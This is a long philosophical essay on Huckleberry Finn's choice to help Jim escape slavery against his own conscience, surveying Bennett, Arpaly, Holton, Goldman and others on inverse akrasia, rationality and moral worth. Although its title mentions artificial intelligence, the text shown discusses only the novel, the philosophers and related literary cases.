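# When sympathy overrides sincerely held bad moral principles: Huckleberry Finn, Himmler and artificial intelligence

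## What does Huckleberry Finn do, and why does it puzzle philosophers?

People sometimes sincerely believe that morality requires them to do something cruel, then find that they cannot do it because they feel for the person who would suffer. Moral philosophers study these conflicts because what a person thinks is right usually agrees with how they respond to someone else's pain or need, but in these cases it does not. In the best-known example, from Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), a white boy from slave-owning Missouri helps a Black man escape from slavery. He believes he is doing wrong but cannot bring himself to stop.

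The philosophical discussion of Huck goes back to *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974), a paper by Jonathan Bennett, then at the University of British Columbia. The paper compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the Nazi SS, and the Calvinist theologian Jonathan Edwards, two men whose terrible principles, unlike Huck's, prevailed. Philosophers have argued about Huck ever since, and following their arguments requires knowing four episodes of the novel in some detail.

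### The story

Huck, the narrator, is 13 or 14, and the story takes place along the Mississippi in the 1830s or 1840s. His father is a violent drunk. A widow in the fictional town of St. Petersburg has taken Huck in to civilise him. Her sister, Miss Watson, who owns Jim, drills Huck in spelling and lectures him about heaven and hell.

In chapter 8 Huck has faked his own murder to escape his father and is hiding on an island in the Mississippi, where he finds Jim hiding too. Jim won't explain why he is there until Huck promises to keep it secret. He then admits that he has run away because he overheard Miss Watson planning to sell him down to New Orleans for eight hundred dollars. Huck is startled but keeps his promise. He says people will call him an abolitionist (someone who wants slavery ended, and in his town an insult) and despise him for keeping quiet, but that this makes no difference.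 The two later set off downriver by raft for Cairo, Illinois, where the Ohio River joins the Mississippi. They plan to take a steamboat from there up the Ohio to the free states.

In chapter 15, Huck and Jim lose each other in fog, Huck in the canoe and Jim on the raft. When Huck finds the raft again, Jim is asleep and the deck is littered with dirt and branches. As a joke, Huck pretends he never left and Jim dreamed it all. Jim believes him and interprets the dream. Then Huck points to the mess on the deck and asks what that stands for, and Jim works out what has happened. He says that his heart nearly broke when he thought Huck was lost, that he cried with relief to find him safe, and that all Huck had been thinking about was how to make a fool of him. He calls the mess trash and says that people who shame their friends are trash too. Huck needs fifteen minutes to bring himself to apologise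 to a Black man, but he does it and never regrets it. He cites no principle against the joke. He apologises because he has seen that it hurt Jim, and he has to overcome what his town taught him about race to do it.

Chapter 16 is the episode that philosophers discuss most. Huck and Jim think they are close to Cairo, and Jim cannot keep still for excitement. Huck is restless too, because he has realised that Jim is nearly free and blames himself for it. He tells himself that he never took Jim from his owner, Miss Watson, but he knew that Jim was running away and could have paddled ashore and told somebody. He feels that she did nothing to deserve this from him, since she had tried to teach him to read and to behave. Then Jim says that he will save up to buy his wife, that they will both work to buy their two children, and that if the children's owner will not sell, they will get an abolitionist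 to steal them. Huck is appalled, because he thinks of the children as belonging to a man who never did him any harm. He resolves to go ashore at the first light and turn Jim in, and he immediately feels better.

A light appears, and Huck takes the canoe, pretending he only wants to find out whether they have reached Cairo. Jim spreads his old coat in the bottom for Huck to sit on. As the canoe pulls away, Jim calls out that he will owe his freedom to Huck, who is the best friend he has ever had and the only one he has now. Huck slows down, no longer certain whether he is glad he started. When he is fifty yards off, Jim calls out that Huck is the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick, but he still tells himself he has to go through with it.

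Just then two armed men in a skiff stop him. They are hunting five runaways, and they ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries for a second or two to tell them the truth, but by his own account he "warn't man enough—hadn't the spunk of a rabbit", and he says the man is white.

The men decide to see for themselves. Huck begs them to come, saying that his father is sick on board and that everyone else has refused to help tow the raft. When they ask what the sickness is, he stammers and lets them guess that it is smallpox. They back away, leave him forty dollars in gold and advise him to try a town twenty miles further down. Huck returns to the raft sure that he has done wrong, but he thinks he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He sees no use in learning to do right when it is more trouble and leaves him feeling the same, so he decides to do whatever comes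 handiest from now on.

By chapter 31 two swindlers have attached themselves to the raft, and one of them has sold Jim out for forty dollars. A farmer named Phelps is now holding him. Huck first thinks that if Jim has to be a slave, he would be better off near his family, so perhaps Huck should send word home. He gives up the idea because Miss Watson would probably sell Jim down the river anyway, and because the whole town would learn what Huck had done. Thinking about that disgrace brings back his guilt, which now becomes religious. Huck concludes that Providence has been watching him steal a poor old woman's slave, and that people who act as he has go to everlasting fire. He kneels to pray but cannot, because he knows he does not really mean to reform. So he writes Miss Watson a note saying where Jim is, and feels clean of sin for the first time in his life.

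Then Huck sits and thinks. He remembers Jim standing Huck's watch as well as his own so that Huck could keep sleeping, and how glad Jim was when Huck came back out of the fog. He cannot think of a memory that would harden him against Jim. He picks up the note, trembling, and holds his breath. Then he says to himself, "All right, then, I'll go to hell" (in the Mark Twain Project's scholarly text), and tears the note up. He decides to steal Jim out of slavery again and go back to wickedness, which he was brought up to.

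Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong. Twain finished the book some twenty years after the Civil War, and Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, takes it as fairly uncontroversial that Twain by then thought both slavery and racism immoral. Huck therefore condemns himself for acts that his author could approve of.

### Sympathy, morality and conscience

Bennett uses "sympathy" for every sort of fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness, horrified compassion for someone's pain, and reluctance to do something that will bring another person misfortune. These feelings are not moral judgments, although sympathy for someone in distress may lead a person to help, or even to think that they ought to help.

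Bennett defines a morality as a set of principles of action that a person sincerely accepts, so that for this person acting well means living up to them. The principles need not be decent. He calls a morality "bad" when he deeply disapproves of its principles. He admits that he cannot prove his own principles are better, but says he does not need to, because he expects readers to agree about his examples, such as slavery.

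He does not define conscience separately, but he treats obeying it as the same thing as following one's principles. Conscience in this sense is a person's judgement of their own conduct against a moral code, so it can be no sounder than that code. Huck learned his code in rural Missouri, where his neighbours treated owning slaves like owning any other property. Huck himself thinks little of conscience. In chapter 33, feeling guilty about something he had no part in, he complains that a person's conscience goes for him whether he did right or wrong, and says he would poison a dog that had no more sense than that.

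Bennett thinks that bad principles can be just as hard to keep as good ones. If someone sincerely accepts a code, it can require things that he strongly wants not to do, and then he needs resolve to do them. Huck's principles require him to hand over a friend, which takes nerve, much as it would to report one's own brother for a serious crime. Huck feels relief when he decides to do his duty and contempt for himself when he fails, as people usually do in such a struggle, so he could not tell from the struggle that his duty was monstrous.

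Sympathy can also conflict with good principles. Bennett asks his readers to picture a sick, miserable small child who clings to his mother and screams in terror when she tries to pass him to the doctor. If she acted on her sympathy rather than on the good principle that a sick child needs examining, she would hold him close and keep the doctor away. Most people would agree that this might be wrong of her, though understandable.

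The comparison matters because Huck sees himself as being in that mother's position, letting a soft heart keep him from what has to be done. We judge the two cases in opposite ways because we accept the mother's principle and reject his. We could not tell which of them ought to give in from the strength of their feelings or the pain of their struggle alone.

### All the arguments favour betrayal

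For most modern readers, morality and sympathy would both favour helping Jim. If they felt torn, it would be because of something like greed for the reward or fear of punishment. Huck's case is useful to philosophers because all his principles conflict with his feeling for his friend.

Bennett's central observation is that everything in chapter 16 that looks like an argument favours turning Jim in. Huck reflects that he knew Jim was escaping and could have told someone, that Miss Watson had been good to him, and that the man who owned Jim's children had done him no harm. He blames the situation on his own failure to think. When Jim calls out across the water, Huck loses his resolve, paddles more slowly and feels sick, but he does not consider the claims of friendship or come to see his situation differently. At the decisive moment he weighs nothing up and simply fails to say what he believes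 he should say. Bennett quotes with approval the critic M. J. Sidnell, who wrote that Huck finds many reasons for giving Jim up and none for stealing him.

This account of chapter 16 seems right, though one detail is open to doubt. Jim's second call is about a promise, which sounds very much like a reason. Bennett replies that promises to slaves probably do not count in Huck's morality. But in chapter 8 Huck gives Jim his word and says he will keep it whatever people call him, so a promise to a slave counted for something then. Clarke finds it surprising that Huck's conscience does not trouble him about this promise for so long. He suggests that it did not trouble him at first because Jim faced being sold, which would have separated him from his wife and children and probably meant harsher work, and Huck disapproved of splitting up families even by the standards he had grown up with. If so,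 Huck had considerations on Jim's side available to him, but he does not raise any of them in chapter 16, when they matter.

Chapter 31 fits less neatly, because the memories that stop Huck from sending the note are of particular kindnesses. Another person might well have argued from them that he owed Jim better because Jim had been good to him. Huck does not make that argument. He says only that he could not find anything to harden him against Jim. Bennett's critics discuss at length whether someone can respond to a reason without ever stating it as one.

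### Akrasia and inverse akrasia

Bennett attributes Huck's silence in front of the slave hunters to weakness of will. Philosophers often call such actions "akratic", from the Greek *akrasia*, which means lack of self-control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People act akratically when they act against their own judgment of what is best, all things considered. For example, someone acts akratically if she keeps watching television while still thinking she ought to go to bed. Contemporary writers mostly apply the word to single actions rather than to a person's character.

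Huck acts against his own judgment, as people do in ordinary akrasia, but his judgment is mistaken and his action is right. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder named this pattern "inverse akrasia" in 1999. Clarke explains it as doing what one should do despite one's best judgment. Some definitions are narrower. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* reserves the term for people who do the right thing for the right reasons, and deserve praise for it, despite judging on reflection that they were acting wrongly. The wider definition is the better starting point because people disagree about whether Huck had the right reasons and whether he deserves praise.

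It isn't obvious that Huck was weak, though both he and Bennett say he was. He can't bring himself to tell two armed men the truth, but within a minute he deceives them with great skill. When he tears up the note, he believes he is choosing eternal hellfire, which doesn't look much like a failure of nerve. If by then he has decided that, all things considered, he will help Jim, he may not be acting against his judgment in the sense that akrasia requires, even though he still thinks the act is a sin.

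Whether Huck deserves praise is a separate question. He did the right thing, and made some sacrifice to do it, but he thought it was wicked. Some people will want to admire him all the more for that. Others will say that he had a soft heart and that Jim was lucky, since a boy moved only by feeling might have been moved just as easily by Miss Watson's tears.

That worry raises the question of whether anyone should rely on feelings like Huck's. The mother with the sick child shows how such feelings can go wrong when the principle is a good one. Huck's own feelings are also inconsistent. A few chapters after tearing up the note, he joins his friend Tom Sawyer in tormenting the captive Jim for a game.

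## Did Huck really believe he was doing wrong, and was he irrational?

Whether Huck was irrational depends on what he believed when he told the slave hunters that the man on his raft was white. If he still thought that, all things considered, he ought to give Jim up, he acted against his own judgment, which philosophers usually count as a failure of reason. If he no longer knew what he thought, he was not irrational in this way, because he had no judgment to act against.

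The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains why such cases look odd. Its example is Joseph, who freely takes one option while judging another to be better all things considered. We might suspect that Joseph really thinks the option he took is better for him, and only believes that most people would prefer the other. A reader can similarly doubt that Huck really believes he is doing wrong, although the philosophers who first wrote about him mostly did not.

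### Feeling and reason

Bennett thinks Huck sincerely judges that he should turn Jim in, and that a feeling, rather than another judgment, defeats this one. Huck's decision back on the raft to do whatever comes handiest fits this account. Bennett reads it as giving up morality altogether, because Huck cannot conceive of any morality except the one he learned from his town. Huck never considers that nobody can own a person, and that helping Jim therefore cannot be theft.

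Bennett also endorses the stronger claim that Huck's concern for Jim "is and remains irrational". The remark comes from a passage by Sidnell, which Bennett quotes and calls precisely correct as a whole. Jenny Teichman's *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply published a year later in the same journal, disputes the implication that when sympathy overrides morality, irrationality has overridden reason, even if the result is good.

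The step she questions does look too quick. Bennett shows that Huck's feeling is unreasoned, since Huck did not argue his way to it and could not argue for it, but this does not show that the feeling is contrary to reason. Someone who snatches a toddler back from the kerb has not reasoned either, and we would not call that contrary to reason. To conclude that Huck is irrational, Bennett needs a further premise, most obviously that it is always irrational to act against one's own best judgment.

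### Acting rationally against one's best judgment

Nomy Arpaly rejected that premise in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000). One of her examples is Sam, a college student who thinks he should become a hermit. Suppose Sam reached this conclusion by ignoring most of what he knows about himself, for instance that he is miserable alone and works best among friends. He cannot bring himself to leave because of the knowledge he ignored. Sam then acts against his judgment, but staying fits everything he believes and wants better than becoming a hermit would.

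*acting rationally* (2019), an exposition of Arpaly's paper, retells another of her cases. Emily is studying for a doctorate in chemistry and judges that she should carry on. She is also dissatisfied and unmotivated, with good reason, because her talents lie elsewhere and the programme does not suit her research interests. She leaves these reasons out when she deliberates. One day she quits on an impulse, and she might well call this irrational herself. A few years later, settled in another job, she can say exactly why she left. Arpaly thinks Emily was more rational to quit than she would have been to follow her judgment and stay.

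Arpaly argues that people often act for reasons without deliberating. She is replying to the objection that Emily did not act for these reasons, since she was not aware of them, and that things simply turned out well. A tennis player has no time to deliberate between strokes, yet we credit her for a brilliant one. Arpaly also describes "dawning", in which people change their minds without deliberation after long exposure to new evidence. In a variant of the story, Emily takes in the reasons for quitting over three years, and then it dawns on her that she should go.

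These replies establish less than Arpaly needs, because neither the tennis player nor Emily in the variant acts against her own judgment. The tennis player does not think she ought to play a different stroke, and by the time Emily leaves, she has come to think she should. The examples do show that a person can respond to a reason without first stating it to herself, which is the part of the first Emily story that seemed suspicious.

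Arpaly does not advise anyone to act against their best judgment. Nobody could follow that advice, because deciding to follow it would change their judgment about what to do. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post on Arpaly's later book *Unprincipled Virtue*, explains this with her distinction between an account of rationality and an instruction manual. An account can truly describe someone as more rational for having acted against her judgment, even though no manual could include the instruction to do so.

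A reader of the post objected that a person's judgment is her best guess, so if she thinks option A has a 90 percent chance of winning, choosing A is rational even if it loses. The author replied that this example involves a mistake about the facts, whereas Arpaly's cases involve a mistake about what one's own beliefs and desires support. In the author's example, a new mother judges during a bout of depression that her baby will ruin her life and that she ought to abandon it. She can't bring herself to do so because she loves the child. Her friends can all see that she does, and they would say that her common sense had won. She would be even more rational without the crazy judgment, but given that she has it, acting against it is more rational than following it.

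Huck is harder to fit to this pattern, because his judgment agrees with almost everything anyone has told him, while the mother's is crazy by the standard of what she believes and wants. Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* quotes Twain's recollection of his schooldays in Missouri, when the papers printed nothing against slavery and preachers taught that God approved of it. A boy who relied on such sources would have had fair grounds for his view.

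On the raft, however, Huck has learned that Jim worries about his children and can be hurt by a cruel joke. He doesn't consider any of this when his conscience troubles him. Arpaly's argument applies only if what he has learned is evidence about how people may treat Jim, and not just the reason he is fond of him. In that case, Huck's lie fits what he knows better than his judgment does. It does seem to be evidence, since much of what the town believed about slaves would be hard to keep believing after living with Jim. But unlike Emily, Huck never becomes able to say what his reasons were.

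Alan Goldman also defends Huck's rationality, but without relying on reasons that Huck has failed to notice. According to the summary of his *Huckleberry Finn and Moral Motivation* (2010) on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Huck is not irrational in being unmotivated to follow his explicit moral judgments. Goldman's opponents include philosophers in Kant's tradition, who hold that reason requires people to be moved by what they judge to be right. He returned to the novel in a later book. According to William & Mary, where he taught, he thinks Huck's case shows that reason neither requires moral motivation nor forbids acting immorally.

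"Unmotivated" seems too strong for chapter 16, where Huck's judgment gets him into the canoe and keeps him paddling after he has begun to feel sick. Goldman's view suits chapter 31 better, where Huck's judgment that helping Jim is a sin does not settle his decision. Anyone who thinks this decision must be irrational has to explain what mistake Huck makes in choosing his friend over his own salvation, apart from his mistake about what salvation requires.

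### What Twain added on stage

Bennett, Arpaly and Goldman all assume that Huck judged the lie to be wrong. Richard Holton, a philosopher at Cambridge, doubts it.

He begins by distinguishing akrasia from weakness of will, though "weakness of will" is a common translation of "akrasia". He thinks that in ordinary English a weak-willed person is an irresolute one, who drops a resolution without good reason. Whether the reason was good enough depends on the standards for keeping resolutions, not on whether the resolution was decent. A person who changes his mind too easily can be irresolute without being akratic.

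By this standard, Holton thinks Huck is plausibly weak-willed twice. In chapter 8 Huck resolves to keep Jim's secret, but in chapter 16 he sets out to reveal it. Holton admits that the first case is open to dispute, because Huck's pangs of conscience might have been a good reason to reconsider. Huck then drops his new resolution to tell, though he seems to have learned nothing in the meantime that should have made him revise it. We are glad he dropped it, but he still failed to stick to his plan.

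Radoilska disputes this division in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*. Drawing on Aristotle, she argues that akrasia is the central failure and that the weakness Holton describes is a secondary one, an unsuccessful attempt to deal with akrasia. On her view, when someone's resolution wavers, we still have to ask what they judged best. Holton needs an answer to that question too, because irresolution alone doesn't show whether Huck was akratic.

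His evidence comes from Twain's public readings of the novel. In 1895, after his publishing house and a typesetting machine he had backed both failed, Twain set off on a year-long lecture tour around the world. The Mark Twain Project's *Mark Twain's Revisions for Public Reading, 1895–1896* reproduces pages of the novel that he marked up for the tour. He first read from chapter 16 in Minneapolis on 23 July, under the title "Small-pox & a lie save Jim", and included it in nearly every performance for the next three months.

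Holton relies on two lines that Twain added to the canoe scene for the stage. In the book, when Jim calls out that Huck is his best friend, Huck is no longer certain whether he is glad he started. On stage he added, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." After Jim's second call Huck feels sick, and in the second added line he says that he "just let go and give up", before he tells himself that he has to turn Jim in. Holton concludes that by this point Huck has no judgment about what is best, and only the force of his resolution carries him on. On this reading, Huck is not akratic when he lies, because he is not acting against a judgment.

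This is good evidence that Huck wavers, but it doesn't show what he believes when the men question him. "I got to do it" can mean that he is still carrying out a plan, as Holton reads it, or that he still thinks he has a duty. A moment later he tries to brace himself to tell the truth, which fits either reading. After the men leave, he says in the Mark Twain Project's *Chapter XVI* that he "knowed very well" he had done wrong.

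Other things that Twain wrote for the tour support different answers. In an introduction drafted on the way to Australia, printed by the Mark Twain Project, he proposed that in a moral emergency "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". He wrote that in the chapter a sound heart collides with a "deformed conscience", and conscience loses. That favours Holton, because a guide is more than a blind push. But Twain also explained in the introduction that the whole community regarded slave property as sacred, and that it had seemed natural to him that Huck should feel this and approve it. So Twain's Huck does accept the code. In another notebook entry, probably written in Melbourne that autumn, Huck's conscience is sorry that he had done wrong, while Huck is awfully glad that he "hadn't done right". This Huck still calls the lie wrong but is pleased with it anyway.

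Perhaps the best reading of chapter 16 is that Huck's judgment wavers. He is sure when he resolves to tell, unsure in the canoe and sure again on the raft. If so, whether he was akratic depends on what he thought during a second or two, and Twain does not describe that moment closely enough to settle the question. Twain wrote the stage lines more than ten years after the novel, when he was adapting the scene for an audience. They are evidence of how he had come to see Huck, and perhaps of how he had always seen him.

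### Conscience as a monitor

Huck's certainty after the event is the main difficulty for Holton, who deals with it by asking what conscience is. Some have thought it a source of moral knowledge, as Cardinal Newman did when he took it to be something like an echo of God's voice. Others treat it as a way of policing oneself by a code one already has. Holton finds the second idea in Twain, except that Huck's conscience applies any code he has absorbed, including codes that contradict each other, and so troubles him whatever he does.

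Twain's marked copy, in the Mark Twain Project's transcription, supports this by adding a remark that a conscience is "put in you just to object". In a version from May 1896, for the South African part of the tour, Huck loses his temper with his conscience. He complains that it will keep him awake for a week because he saved Jim, and would have done the same if he had given Jim up. He tells it that it does not know right from wrong. Holton therefore thinks that when Huck describes himself as having "done wrong", he may mean only what his conscience counts as wrong. On that reading, Huck has stopped trusting his conscience about morality, whereas Bennett supposed that he gives up morality itself on the raft.

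Holton also argues that if Huck's conscience would have tormented him for betraying Jim, Huck must have held some code by which betraying Jim was wrong. That code could only have come from his feeling for Jim. Huck must therefore already have recognised that feeling as moral, so his struggle was between two moral demands.

The argument is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the 1896 version, in which Huck blames his conscience for both sleepless weeks. In the published chapter he says only that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He might have felt bad as people do when they lose a friend, without thinking that he had broken any rule.

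Twain did not hold to one theory of conscience either. In a notebook entry reproduced in *January 3, 1897*, from Twain's Geography, he looked back at a story he had published some twenty years earlier, in which a man meets his conscience in the form of a malignant dwarf. He had written it to explain the feeling that another person lives in us, free and independent of us, and he now believed he had a new explanation. In the story, as Holton tells it, the man kills the dwarf and then murders thirty-eight people in a fortnight over old grudges. Twain evidently did not think people would be better off with no conscience at all.

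### Does sympathy bring moral belief with it?

The underlying disagreement is about what sympathy is. Bennett thinks sympathy may have the further effect of making someone think they ought to help, but it need not. Holton thinks the connection is much closer, and he compares it with sight. When we see something, we normally just find ourselves believing it, without treating the experience as evidence and working out what to believe. Similarly, he suggests, feeling for someone who is suffering immediately makes us believe that their suffering matters morally, whether we want to or not.

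We can resist this pressure. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. Holton thinks a person can likewise come to regard his sympathy as a moral illusion and try to discount it, but he will still feel conflicted.

If this is right, feeling and judgment are much less separate than Bennett's argument requires. Huck's arguments are one-sided, but they show only what he can put into words, and he may half believe much more. Twain remembered being in a similar state. Holton quotes his account of seeing a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore when Twain was ten. The boy knew that the man had a right to do it, but it seemed to him "a pitiful thing and somehow wrong", though he could not have explained why. He felt pity and sensed that the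 act was wrong at the same time, without any argument connecting the two.

Still, the comparison with sight is compatible with Huck having a settled judgment. A person who has measured the lines believes they are equal even though they look unequal. Huck could likewise have felt the full force of his sympathy and still have believed, as Bennett thinks he did, that he ought to turn Jim in. Sympathy may also influence belief more in some cases than in others. We can feel sorry for the loser of a fair race without being at all inclined to think the winner did anything wrong. But the comparison does explain why Huck is so torn, which Bennett treats simply as a clash between a principle and a feeling.

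### An older case: Neoptolemus

Sophocles wrote about a similar change of heart in *Philoctetes*. Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus, the young son of Achilles, to trick Philoctetes out of his bow, which the Greeks want for their war against Troy. Neoptolemus thinks that lying is dishonourable, but he agrees because so much is at stake, including his own fame. He lies and gets the bow, but then he is ashamed, confesses, and eventually gives it back. Arpaly and Schroeder count both this and Huck's lie as inverse akrasia.

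Aristotle discusses Neoptolemus twice in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and denies that he is akratic. Holton gives two explanations. The first is only terminological, since Aristotle seems to have reserved the word for bad acts, which would make inverse akrasia impossible by definition. The second is that Aristotle describes Neoptolemus as having given up the belief that he should lie, so he is no longer acting against it. The play supports this description, because Neoptolemus speaks of his confusion and of having agonised over the matter before he tells the truth.

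Huck's case is less like Neoptolemus's than it seems. Neoptolemus chooses between honour and advantage, and he knows all along which is which. When he agrees to the trick, he says that he will set aside his sense that it is wrong. Huck has no respectable name for his sympathy for Jim, and his town has taught him that helping Jim escape is stealing.

Holton also reports Elena Cagnoli Fiecconi's reading of Aristotle, on which akrasia means acting against one's underlying commitments rather than against one's judgement at the time. Neoptolemus was committed to acting honourably, so on this reading he would not have been akratic even if he had still thought that the lie was the best thing to do.

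Matilde Liberti applies a similar idea to both characters in *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024). As the subtitle indicates, she regards their inverse akrasia as only alleged and argues for moral incapacity instead. Philosophers use that term for things a person cannot do because of who they are, rather than because they lack strength, as when someone says that she could never inform on her brother. According to Holton, Liberti traces what Huck and Neoptolemus do to an underlying moral identity. This would explain why the words won't come when Huck tries to speak to the slave hunters.

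Holton finds Liberti's account much more plausible for Neoptolemus than for Huck. He can easily imagine Huck giving Jim up, though not without a struggle. The novel partly supports this, since in chapter 31 Huck gets as far as writing the note to Miss Watson. If he were incapable of betraying Jim, he presumably wouldn't have got that far, unless he was incapable only of the last step. Neoptolemus can also return to an idea of himself as his father's son and an honourable man. Huck thinks he was brought up to wickedness, so if he has the kind of moral identity Liberti describes, he doesn't know it.

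### How much depends on the novel

Arpaly replied in 2015 that whether she had understood Twain correctly "was not material to my argument". Julia Markovits had said much the same in 2010, when she wrote that what counts is that we can imagine someone who acts rightly while really believing that he is acting wrongly. We could stipulate a boy who remains certain to the end that he ought to turn Jim in, but lies to save him anyway.

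This change barely affects Arpaly's argument about rationality, which rests mostly on the cases of Sam and Emily. Bennett's distinction also still holds as a description of how a mind could work. Goldman can use the stipulated boy too, provided we agree that the boy is rational, which is the point in dispute.

Holton thinks that replacing Twain's Huck with a boy stipulated by a philosopher loses something. Many kinds of mind are possible in principle, but moral psychologists want to know how actual people behave, so an invented boy is useful to them only if he resembles real ones. There is some reason to think Twain's Huck does, because Twain grew up in the same kind of town, with the same beliefs about slavery and with black friends whom he never quite treated as equals. The stipulated boy isn't based on any such experience. Holton accepts that people often do the right thing after akratically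 abandoning a mistaken view. But he thinks people rarely act for a moral reason with no idea that they are doing so, and he argues that Arpaly and Schroeder's other examples, including Oskar Schindler, do not show this either.

If we change the story, we also lose our reaction to Huck as evidence. Readers who like him for lying to the slave hunters have by then spent many pages with him and Jim, and Holton points out that we cannot assume they would feel the same about a different story. They might admire Huck partly because they sense that he half knows better. Clarke insists even more on staying faithful to the novel, and argues that a careful reading of the whole book, including its last part, does not support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw from it.

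The same demand causes trouble for Holton's reading of chapter 31. He thinks we should understand Huck's decision to tear up the note in much the same way as the lie, but he acknowledges that Twain never reworked that scene for the stage, so it contains nothing like the added lines about not being able to tell right from wrong. Huck expects to go to hell for what he is about to do, and he does not sound unsure whether it is a sin.

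## Does Huck deserve praise for what he did?

Huck expects to go to hell for helping Jim. Most readers think he deserves praise, but it isn't obvious what for. He did the right thing, but people sometimes do the right thing for reasons that do them no credit. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly imagines two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to. The donors do not deserve equal praise, even though their gifts are equally good.

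The moral worth of an action is the degree to which the agent deserves moral praise or blame for it. Philosophers who disagree about what makes actions right can still agree that moral worth is different from rightness. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought that a person's motive doesn't affect whether an action is right but greatly affects what we should think of the person. So even someone who judges whether Huck's lie was right purely by its results has to ask why he told it before deciding whether he deserves praise.

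### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Arpaly starts from Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty increases his profits. He does the right thing, but we give him no moral credit because it seems accidental that his action is right. His fairness would still seem accidental even if the pursuit of profit always led to right action, so the problem isn't just that greed is an unreliable guide. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a superior novel. The grocer's reason for charging fair prices is as unrelated to what makes them right as this reader's reason for choosing the book is to what makes it good.

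She concludes that people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right. If giving to famine relief is right because people are starving, then someone who gives for that reason deserves praise, whether or not they also think about morality.

Kantians usually say instead that people deserve praise for doing what is right because it is right. Arpaly argues that this motive is not enough, using the example of Ron, a Jewish extremist who sees nothing wrong with killing people in general but thinks it wrong to kill another Jew. Ron badly wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but he holds back because he wants to act rightly and correctly believes that he ought to spare her. Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong, so Ron deserves no praise for sparing her.

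Arpaly doesn't think the motive is necessary either. She describes a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* in people's faces and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his fellow students. If acting for moral reasons requires acting on one's moral principles, he is a bad person who happens to do good. Arpaly thinks we usually treat people like him as good people who are incompetent at abstract thought, the opposite of people with liberal opinions who cross the road when they see someone of another race.

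The student is a less decisive example than Ron, because we don't know why he helps. He might enjoy feeling needed. We assume he is kind because kindness is the usual explanation for such behaviour. If we learned he was helping so that people would owe him favours, we would stop praising him.

Arpaly considers two possible explanations of why Huck helps Jim. In one, he is moved by some primitive mechanism, like the human soft spot for animals with big eyes. Huck would then deserve no praise, because he would not be acting for a reason at all. She attributes something like this reading to Bennett, whose Huck she describes as merely squeamish and soft-hearted.

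She prefers the other explanation, in which the way Huck sees Jim gradually departs from his official opinions. On the raft he keeps noticing that Jim shares his language, his knowledge, his ignorance and his superstitions. He never concludes from this that Jim is a person just like himself, but he increasingly treats him as one, and to his own surprise he apologises to him. When the chance comes to turn Jim in, Huck is reluctant largely because he has come to perceive Jim as a person. Jim's personhood also makes it right to help him. Huck, whom she calls "a good boy with imperfect knowledge", therefore acts for the right reason, although he does not know that it is the right reason or that he is acting on it.

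This contrast is unfair to Bennett. He defines sympathy as "just a feeling for him in his plight", and someone's plight is a much better reason to help him than the size of his eyes. If betraying Jim is wrong partly because of the misery awaiting him, then Bennett's Huck also responds to something that makes his action right, even if he has no sense of Jim as an equal. By her own standard, Arpaly should praise this Huck too, though perhaps less. How much less depends on what makes actions right, and she admits that her account is incomplete until we know that.

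### How deep is Huck's concern?

Arpaly also thinks people deserve more praise the more deeply they care about what makes their action right. A person can care deeply without having strong feelings at the time or approving of the fact that they care. How much it takes to stop them from acting is a better sign of how deeply they care. She describes someone who goes on helping others through severe depression, someone who helps only while her own life is going well, and someone who gives to charity one Sunday morning because the phone rings and her credit card is near the bed. All three may act for moral reasons, but the first deserves the most praise and the last very little.

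This is also how she distinguishes Huck from Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. According to Arpaly, Goebbels's diaries and some of his speeches show that he had frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he blamed on fatigue and stress and overcame fairly easily. She imagines that one evening he is too tired to overcome his compassion and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acted for the same reasons as Huck, we would hardly praise him. His compassion is shallow, and his tiredness explains most of what he did, whereas Huck does not need to be tired to help Jim.

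Someone might object that Huck simply lacks self-control. Arpaly replies that Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to overwhelm a normal amount of self-control. In this respect Huck resembles Aristotle's brave man, who defends his city because he fears disgrace more than death.

The novel gives this reply only partial support. In chapter 16, guilt is enough to send Huck off in the canoe to betray Jim, and he feels better once he has decided to do it. If we measure concern by how much it takes to stop someone from acting on it, his doesn't look very deep here. In chapter 31, he tears up the note that would give Jim away, even though he expects to go to hell for it. If Arpaly is right that deeper concern earns more praise, Huck deserves considerably more for tearing up the note than for the lie in chapter 16 that philosophers usually discuss.

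### How much of the reason must move him?

Elizabeth Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, agrees that Huck deserves praise but finds a puzzle in the theory. In her example, Olivia has a cookie she doesn't want. Instead of throwing it away, she gives it to Annabelle to make her happy. Olivia deserves praise, but Annabelle's happiness is only part of what makes the gift right. It also matters that nobody loses anything by it, that Olivia has not promised the cookie to someone else, and so on. Nobody could be responding to every fact of this kind.

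Trudy also gives Annabelle a cookie to make her happy, but she is obsessed with Annabelle and would do anything to please her, even if it meant hurting other people. Harman thinks Trudy deserves no praise at all, although she responds to the same central feature of the action as Olivia. If Harman is right, responding to one central feature isn't enough to earn praise. But if people had to respond to every feature, nobody would ever earn it.

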